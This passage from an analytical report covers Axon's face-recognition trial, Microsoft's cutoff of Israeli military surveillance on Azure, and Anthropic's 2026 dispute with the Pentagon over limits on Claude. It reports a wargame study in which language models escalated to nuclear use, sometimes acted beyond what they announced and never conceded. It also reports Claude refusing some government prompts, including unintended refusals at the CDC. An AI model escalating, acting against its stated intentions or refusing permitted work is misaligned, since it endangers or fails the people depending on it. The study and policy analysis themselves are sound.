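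At the error rate in the ACLU's 2018 test, cameras checking faces against lists of that size would falsely flag about 15 of every 1,000 strangers they scanned. Newer software with a stricter threshold should produce far fewer false matches. Smith wrote that Axon tunes the system to make misidentification extremely unlikely, even if that means missing some people on the list, but gave no error rates. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

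Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the ethics board, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and objected that nobody outside the police and the company had debated the trial. He said police agencies should not make such a decision alone and vendors should not make it at all. Axon's position is consistent if its 2019 pause was only about reliability, but Axon has not met the board's other condition, a democratic decision beforehand.

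Alberta's privacy commissioner received the privacy assessment for Edmonton police's face recognition trial on the day the police announced the trial. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, the commissioner said the police needed approval before starting, and the police said they did not. The city's police commission had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objection.

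Axon had declined to say whose algorithm it was using, but records that CBC News obtained in 2026 identified the supplier as Corsight AI, an Israeli company. The records also showed that a fault had stopped the matching for a week. Police in Essex, England, had earlier paused their own use of Corsight's software after an assessment raised concerns about possible demographic bias, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. In April 2026 the privacy commissioner was still reviewing the trial, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026), and Edmonton police had not yet issued the report required before any further step.

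Axon has not turned the trial into a product. Axon (2026) did not list face matching among the features of its next camera, which it announced in October 2026. The camera has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, and Axon says the more expensive version will gain new AI capabilities over time. The company could probably add face matching later without replacing the hardware.

### Why the refusals brought no punishment

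There is no public sign that any government punished these companies for refusing. After Microsoft's announcement in June 2020, Richard Grenell, who had recently been acting director of national intelligence, did write on Twitter that the company should lose its federal contracts, and President Trump shared the post. But that September the Pentagon confirmed Microsoft as the winner of JEDI, the cloud contract Google had stopped pursuing.

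The protests help to explain why three companies acted within one week. The Associated Press credits public backlash and a wider debate about racial injustice with helping to push companies into their pauses. Punishing a company for withholding surveillance tools from police would also have been awkward that summer. But Microsoft's refusal in California and Axon's decision both came well before the protests, and neither company suffered for it then.

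The agency that Microsoft turned down could also buy from another supplier, since many companies were selling biometric technology to police forces in 2019, according to ID Tech. This explanation works less well for body cameras, because Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says it has also chosen not to use face matching to identify people proactively. Police who wanted the feature could not get it just by switching to Motorola. They could, however, run recorded footage through separate software. The Edmonton Police Service says on its *Body Worn Video Cameras* page that it may do this with a system it already has.

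The scattered market probably mattered more, because a police department can stop buying from a company but cannot keep it out of other cities or federal contracts. The federal government could, but Microsoft and Axon had not refused the federal government. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Google refused the Pentagon itself when it left Project Maven and still faced no ban.

Like Google's, these refusals did little damage to the customer. Microsoft declined a new sale, and Axon withheld a feature that no department yet depended on. Amazon withdrew a service that some police were using, but they could investigate crimes without it. The limited damage, together with the limited power of local buyers, is an explanation that fits the evidence better than the protests do.

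Axon's public criticism of the technology did not drive customers away either. The company said for six years that face matching was not ready for its cameras, and it remained the dominant US supplier. In 2024 it beat Motorola to a contract to equip the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

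## Microsoft and Israeli military surveillance

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off services that the Israeli military was already using. Journalists had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, which Microsoft's terms prohibit. When Microsoft had earlier refused to supply face recognition, it was mostly turning down new business.

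### What Unit 8200 kept on Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic eavesdropping branch, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of the unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit had moved audio files of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

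Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it had labeled suspects. Azure let the unit store the calls of millions, so officers could go back to what people had said before they came under suspicion. Sources in the unit described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, had won support for the project in late 2021 at a meeting with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area of Azure for the unit's use.

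By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other Israeli units also bought cloud services from Microsoft. The figure is therefore an upper limit for the part of Unit 8200's archive stored in the Netherlands.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the military had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was where "they find the excuse". Several sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. All of these claims come from unnamed people, and Microsoft's later findings do not address them. The evidence that the archive was stored with Microsoft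 is stronger, since the company's records partly confirmed it.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source doubted that this was true of the managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, who knew that the unit had run out of storage space and that the files were audio. Microsoft also had little incentive to ask, because it had estimated in internal documents from 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

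### From "no evidence" to a cutoff

Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology once. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military was using Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages, which it transcribed, translated and checked against its AI targeting systems. Microsoft employees protested, and on May 15 Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

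Microsoft acknowledged in May that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines or what the Israeli defense ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the phone calls were reportedly on Azure, which Microsoft runs itself, and the reviewers had missed them despite interviewing dozens of employees and reading internal documents.

Nine days after the August investigation appeared, Microsoft said it was bringing in the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting" and had disabled some of the ministry's services.

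Microsoft reached this conclusion without listening to any recordings. Smith wrote that the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Because cloud companies charge by use, they have to know how much each customer stores and which services it runs, but not what is in the files.

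These records contradicted the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), whose spokesperson had denied after the August report that Microsoft had ever helped the military store or process data. But billing records cannot show that a file is a phone call or that the speakers are civilians. Microsoft depended on the press for those details, and Smith thanked the Guardian for reporting based partly on sources who "had information we could not access".

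The finding of a breach was therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report on the matter, records that the company invited the ministry to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer, but it did not restore the services.

Both reviews searched Microsoft's own records. The main difference was that the journalists had told the second team which unit to examine, what sort of files it was storing and in which country. Without the leak, Microsoft would probably have stood by its May statement.

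### What stopped and what continued

Microsoft disabled "specified" ministry subscriptions and the cloud storage and AI services attached to them. Smith did not name the unit that lost access. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press whether it was Unit 8200, although the Guardian reported that it was.

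Most of the relationship continued. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. In its final report, published in June 2026, the company said it still provided the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including translation.

The military also controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them, according to *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after protests, called the decision an "unprecedented win" but said Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit".

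Israel played down the loss. An unnamed security official told the Associated Press that there would be "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts that other officials told Israeli news outlets the unit had expected the cutoff and backed up its data. Ynet News' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relayed the Guardian's account that up to 8,000 terabytes had been moved quickly out of the Dutch data center after the August article. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services, but neither Amazon nor the military commented.

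The officials had an obvious reason to say that the cutoff did not hurt. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued instead that losing the ability to store these calls was liable to harm Israel's security. But if the unit had saved its recordings, it lost mainly time, money and some tools for analyzing them. It had seven weeks to prepare between the article and the cutoff.

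Amazon was a natural place for the data to go because in 2021 it and Google had beaten Microsoft to Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, another joint investigation by the same three outlets, republished by The Wire, reported that the contract prohibits both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaches their terms of service. As reported, this term is at least as broad as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause. Israel had asked for it because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza. The contract thus protected Israel against a cutoff by its main cloud suppliers four years before Microsoft imposed one.

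### Why Microsoft could enforce its terms

A developer can set limits through training, monitoring or the contract. Microsoft set its limit in the contract, where limits are usually hardest to enforce. But Microsoft ran the servers, so it could disable a subscription without going to court or entering an Israeli base. Berger calls this a "kill switch". Anthropic had no such control over the Claude models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Microsoft cannot see software that the Israeli ministry runs on its own machines.

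Berger asks whether a company in Microsoft's position should also worry about governments using Word, Excel or Windows for surveillance. Microsoft can limit its restrictions to Azure if it objects only to hosting the archive. That limit is harder to justify if it objects to the surveillance itself, since an analyst might well write up an intercepted call in Word.

Berger also warns that security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies often cut them off. Israel's reported response was milder. It appears to have moved to suppliers that had given up their right to refuse service by contract. In either case, a company has less leverage from threatening to withdraw after it has done so.

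Microsoft objected on principle. Smith wrote that the company does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" in any country, and he never suggested that Azure had worked badly. The decision resembles Microsoft's refusal to put face recognition on cameras across a foreign capital. It differs from the company's refusal of the California agency's request, which was about errors.

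Legal risk may also have mattered. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft was worried about its legal exposure in Europe, where much of the data was stored, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

### Protests, dismissals and an inquiry in Israel

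Microsoft employees had been campaigning against the Israeli contracts under the name No Azure for Apartheid. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. In August protesters broke into Smith's office, and Microsoft fired two employees. By late September more than a dozen employees had lost their jobs or been arrested after protests. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group, argued in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* that Microsoft should treat these employees as whistleblowers.

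The protests had some effect. Microsoft cited employees' concerns when it explained its first review, but that review cleared the company, and Microsoft reached a different conclusion only after documents leaked. It has since opened a channel for staff to report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously.

Investors had less influence. In July 2025, sixty shareholders together holding about $80 million in stock called for a review of how Microsoft monitors customer misuse. That December, shareholders voted down a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked, according to Ynet News' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*.

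Microsoft also investigated its Israeli office. Globes reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an inquiry into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the defense ministry used Azure. Several managers responsible for governance had also left, and Microsoft France had temporarily taken charge. The inquiry covered other military units besides Unit 8200. Microsoft declined to comment and pointed to its earlier announcement, which said only that Haimovich was leaving after four years.

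The final report in June said that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It did not mention the departures, and nobody had examined what the military's data contained, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* pointed out. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews afterward, and another look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. The clearance review could be important because an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a military customer is doing and be barred from telling headquarters.

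### What the cutoff cost Microsoft

Microsoft has lost defense business in Israel. Globes cited estimates that by May 2026 military computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. The cutoff probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the government had been encouraging its agencies to switch to the Nimbus suppliers since 2021.

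Microsoft's public statements probably did not cause the loss. In May 2025 the company had defended the ministry's conduct, and in September it avoided naming the unit and praised its own work protecting Israel from cyberattacks. The change for the military was that Microsoft had shown it would turn off a service. Even then, Israel seems to have responded much as any dissatisfied customer might, by taking some of its business elsewhere.

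Critics thought Microsoft had done too little. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) records that in October 2025 the organization, Amnesty International and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, alleging that the processing of Palestinians' data had "facilitated war crimes".

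In December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch regulator to investigate as well. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reported that a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands was running an Israeli military app that tracks Palestinians' movements. If so, Microsoft was still hosting surveillance of civilians more than a year after the cutoff.

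## Anthropic's refusal to drop two limits on military use

Microsoft could enforce its terms against the Israeli military because it ran the servers, but Anthropic had only a contract to rely on. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every limit on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By February 26, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop those two, the Pentagon was threatening to shut the company out of defense work.

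### A customer without complaints

The Pentagon had worked under both bans for as long as it had used Claude. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and signed the July 2025 agreement while the bans were in force. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work. In August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not regarded the bans as a security risk before the dispute.

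Anthropic had adapted both its product and its terms to military work. Claude Gov refused fewer requests about classified documents and military operations, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government. Some press coverage cited Anthropic's general policy instead of the looser version the Pentagon's partners had accepted. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), for example, quoted the general policy's ban on "battlefield management applications".

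Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced its two bans through both contracts and safeguards in the models. But neither side in the court case disputes that the limits on the Pentagon existed only in the contract.

### Complaints about police work

Other parts of the government had been less happy with Anthropic. In September 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two senior officials who said the company had turned down contractors who wanted to use Claude for federal law enforcement. Anthropic limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with its models because those agencies conduct surveillance.

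The officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. One said the company was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. They also thought, with some justification, that the rules were vague, because the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in police work. OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that police could monitor people when the law authorized it.

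Contractors could not always switch to another supplier because, according to officials, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. Before its talks with the Pentagon began, Anthropic had angered the administration by opposing a bill to stop states from regulating AI.

Anthropic had intended its limits on police work, but Claude's refusals of prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also in 2025, were a mistake. Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly against Anthropic, but the court found no evidence that the agency considered the refusals malicious or even careless.

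### From one platform to every contract

The negotiations began in the fall of 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic, the Pentagon then extended the demand to every current and future deployment of Claude, including those where it had already accepted the two bans.

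An exchange in early December soured the talks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). An Anthropic spokesman called this account "patently false" and said that every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defense.

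In a later court declaration, Michael described a meeting on December 4, probably the same exchange. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The two accounts may describe different stages of one offer. Anthropic may have first offered exceptions on request and then offered to write one for missile defense into the contract. Amodei told Hegseth in February that Claude could be used to automate missile defense. But if Michael's account is right, the Pentagon had good reason to be alarmed, since no commander can wait for a supplier's permission while missiles are in the air.

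### The question about the Venezuela raid

In early January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in a raid. Albergotti reported that an Anthropic employee afterward asked Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, what part Claude had played. A senior Palantir executive thought the question implied disapproval and told the Pentagon about it. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

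In the government's court evidence, Michael stated that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else, and Michael did not identify any step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Both sides accept that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it imposed any sanctions, that the company had no objection.

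Even so, the question seems to have frightened Pentagon leaders. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael recalled wondering "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight. He took the worry to Hegseth, and said that realizing how much they depended on one supplier was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership." Claude was then the only AI model authorized for classified settings.

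Michael's fear was reasonable, but an "any lawful use" clause would have done little to address it. The clause would have removed Anthropic's right to claim a breach and refuse to supply the next model, but it would not have prevented an outage or a refusal that came from the model's training. A second supplier, which the Pentagon was already looking for, was the better protection against depending on one company.

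### The January order and the emails

On January 9, Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services. In a strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he gave the Pentagon's purchasing chief 180 days, or until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to those contracts. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

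The memorandum favors speed in other ways too. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend). He also listed testing and certification rules among possible "blockers" and set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. In remarks that month, Hegseth promised military AI "without ideological constraints" and said that it "will not be woke" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

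After this order, exempting Anthropic would have meant making an exception to a rule that applied to all suppliers. By late February, the company was also the only one of its peers not supplying the Pentagon's new internal network, according to Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026).

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to early March. On January 15 Amodei explained in detail that the proposed limits were based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the limits "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. If the Pentagon meant this literally, an exception for missile defense could not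 have satisfied it, because the exception depended on that distinction.

In a February 15 email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings, writing that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". The dispute was public by then. Amodei had published an essay calling for limits in January and had given the New York Times an interview on the same subject on February 12, and people familiar with the talks were briefing reporters. According to Anthropic's complaint, an unnamed Pentagon source told Axios that the department was close to declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk and would make it "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

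The limits seem to have started the dispute, since the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop them before the essay or the interview appeared. The publicity then made agreement harder. In their emails both men complained about "noise" in the press, and Amodei objected to what senior officials were saying in public.

Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, a rival of Anthropic that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to The Next Web. This possible conflict of interest is a fair reason to scrutinize his role, but it does not explain the policy, which Hegseth set for every company.

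### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not say that the models were unsafe or insecure. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that the tone was cordial.

At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until late afternoon on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

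Both threats went well beyond ending the contract. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if the Pentagon disliked the terms, the solution was "to cancel the contract".

The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline, but Anthropic said the apparent compromise came with "legalese" that would let the government ignore the limits at will. Amodei told Michael the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Anthropic also said it was not walking away from the talks (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026).

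### What Amodei argued on February 26

Anthropic publicly explained its refusal the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that, to its knowledge, the two bans had not slowed the military's use of Claude. He defended each ban on different grounds.

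Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle. He supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called its use for mass surveillance at home "incompatible with democratic values". He also argued that the law had gaps. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and in the past an agency would have needed many analysts to combine them, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population. A practice could therefore be legal only because Congress had never considered what AI would make possible.

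Amodei left out the warning about over-collection that Anthropic had given in the private talks. The omission made Anthropic's position clearer, because nothing he said about surveillance depended on Claude's accuracy.

Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely", and accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense". But he objected that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and said that Anthropic would not knowingly endanger American troops and civilians.

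Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons without proper oversight could not be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops, and that the necessary safeguards do not exist yet. This concern goes beyond errors, since a weapon could recognize tanks perfectly and still fail to notice that a crew was surrendering. But he presented this, too, as a solvable problem. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and according to Amodei, the Pentagon had not accepted.

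The missile defense exception seems hard to reconcile with the reliability argument. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets by itself, it is not obvious why it should do so when the targets are missiles. A possible answer is that an incoming missile has nobody aboard and leaves no time for a human decision, so an error is less risky and waiting is more dangerous. Anthropic's limit would then be a judgment about when errors are tolerable, which is the kind of judgment military officers consider theirs to make.

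Amodei called the Pentagon's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. A supplier can be both, and Michael's account of the Venezuela raid describes the predicament of depending on a distrusted supplier. But the threatened actions do conflict, because the Pentagon could not sensibly force Anthropic to supply Claude and also exclude Claude as too dangerous to use.

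### The Pentagon's reply

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the military "has no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But he said the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

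Michael had made the argument more fully the week before, telling Breaking Defense and other reporters that Congress writes laws, agencies write regulations, and it is "not democratic" for a company to add its own policies on top. He compared the moment to Google's withdrawal in 2018 and said he hoped Anthropic would come back as Google had. He wanted AI with guardrails "tuned for military applications". The Free Press Journal reported that on February 26 he wrote on X that Amodei was a liar with "a God-complex", and that the Pentagon would always follow the law but would not bend to the "whims" of one company.

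It is fair to ask why the Pentagon would not rule out both uses in a contract if it really wanted neither. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the dispute had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Officers would have to decide, sometimes quickly, whether a use was covered by a ban that a company had written and might interpret broadly. The 2025 complaints about the undefined term "domestic surveillance" show that this worry is not just theoretical.

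Parnell's denial also did not cover the surveillance Amodei feared. Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, but Amodei was concerned about agencies analyzing purchased data, which is legal. As an example of weapons autonomy the Pentagon might want, Michael described shooting down a swarm of drones that attacks a base too fast for people to react. Anthropic says its drafts permitted missile defense "and similar uses", which would probably have covered this.

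Anthropic and the Pentagon mostly agreed on what the Pentagon should do with Claude that winter, but they disagreed about who would decide if the Pentagon later wanted to do more. Anthropic doubted that the law would protect Americans' privacy, while the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to interpret a contract.

### Is Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic's reliability objection rested mostly on a lack of evidence that Claude would be reliable in lethal autonomous warfare. The company's complaint states that it never trained or tested Claude for that use. The complaint adds that language models in general can state false information confidently and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Those are real drawbacks in a weapon, but they do not show how often Claude would attack the wrong target.

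Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven when Google left it, agreed with Anthropic. His support carries weight because he had good reason to side with the Pentagon. O'Brien and Toropin quote him as saying that large language models are "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. He was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google in 2018.

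*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, describes an experiment in which three such models led rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and the models saw them described only in words, without numbers showing how extreme they were. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent accidents.

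Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy. Converted from Payne's percentages, the results were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

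Tactical nuclear weapons are the smaller ones meant for use against military forces. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini chose its war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The models' behavior also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it mostly went further.

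These results have limited bearing on the use that Anthropic refused. Payne's models made a national leader's decisions, such as choosing between diplomacy and nuclear war, which an autonomous weapon would not normally make. They did not interpret sensor data, tell a soldier from a farmer or guide a munition. The models were also playing a game that rewarded winning, and people do not necessarily behave in a game as they would in a real crisis. Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison, but cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

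GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is the most relevant finding. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged the model cautious, perhaps too cautious. Anyone approving a weapon has to predict how it will behave in conditions that tests did not cover, which is hard when its behavior can change so sharply.

Otherwise, the experiment is more relevant to work that Anthropic allowed. Amodei's statement lists simulation and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. Payne's setup is much more like an officer asking a model how to respond to an attack than like a drone looking for tanks. A person can reject the model's advice but may not notice that it leans toward escalation.

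The Pentagon could answer that it does not need a supplier to judge reliability. The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Directive 3000.09 also requires a review of most autonomous weapons. This is a good answer as long as the Pentagon follows its own rules. Hegseth's January memorandum makes that less certain, because the new monthly board could waive the directive, since it is not a statute. There is no public sign that it has done so.

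Anthropic's caution was therefore reasonable even though nobody had shown how badly Claude would perform, because the maker of a system that nobody has tested for killing does not have to prove that it would fail. But Anthropic also needed to state what would resolve its objection. Neither Amodei's statement nor the complaint specifies an error rate or a test that would satisfy the company, so the Pentagon could not know when the ban on autonomous weapons would end.

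### What the two bans left open

On February 28, the first day of US operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International. Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. As of June, the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

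The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a descendant of the project Google had left, to choose targets in Iran. The system used Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them by importance and match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). This use did not cross Anthropic's red line as long as a person remained involved in the decision.

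Amodei confirmed as much in a Bloomberg interview in June. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played. He nevertheless thought the military had followed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision." The Next Web correctly objected that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used Claude, though Amodei had said only that he thought so.

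Anthropic's ban also does not depend on how carefully the person decides. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and reportedly 13,000 by April 6. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that at such speeds human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp". The numbers alone do not prove that this happened, since many officers can review targets at once and planners may have chosen some targets well in advance. But Shanahan shared the concern, asking of a list of a thousand targets, "are they the right targets?"

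Amodei's reliability argument also applies when Claude only proposes targets. If Claude makes too many mistakes to pick targets alone, it will also make mistakes in its proposals, and the reviewing officer has to catch them. Anthropic's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable targeting depended entirely on this human check, but Anthropic had no way of finding out whether the check worked.

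The surveillance ban was narrow too. It protected only Americans, and Amodei expressly supported lawful intelligence work abroad. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians applied in every country, and the company had cut off part of the Israeli military under it. A US agency could have used Claude to search an archive of foreigners' phone calls like the Israeli military's without violating the limit Amodei set in February.

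## The government's sanctions on Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth's deadline for the company to accept "all lawful uses" was still more than an hour away. Hegseth announced a ban covering contractors a little over an hour after Trump's order, and the next week the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. These four measures restricted different people and different activities.

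### Who had to stop doing what

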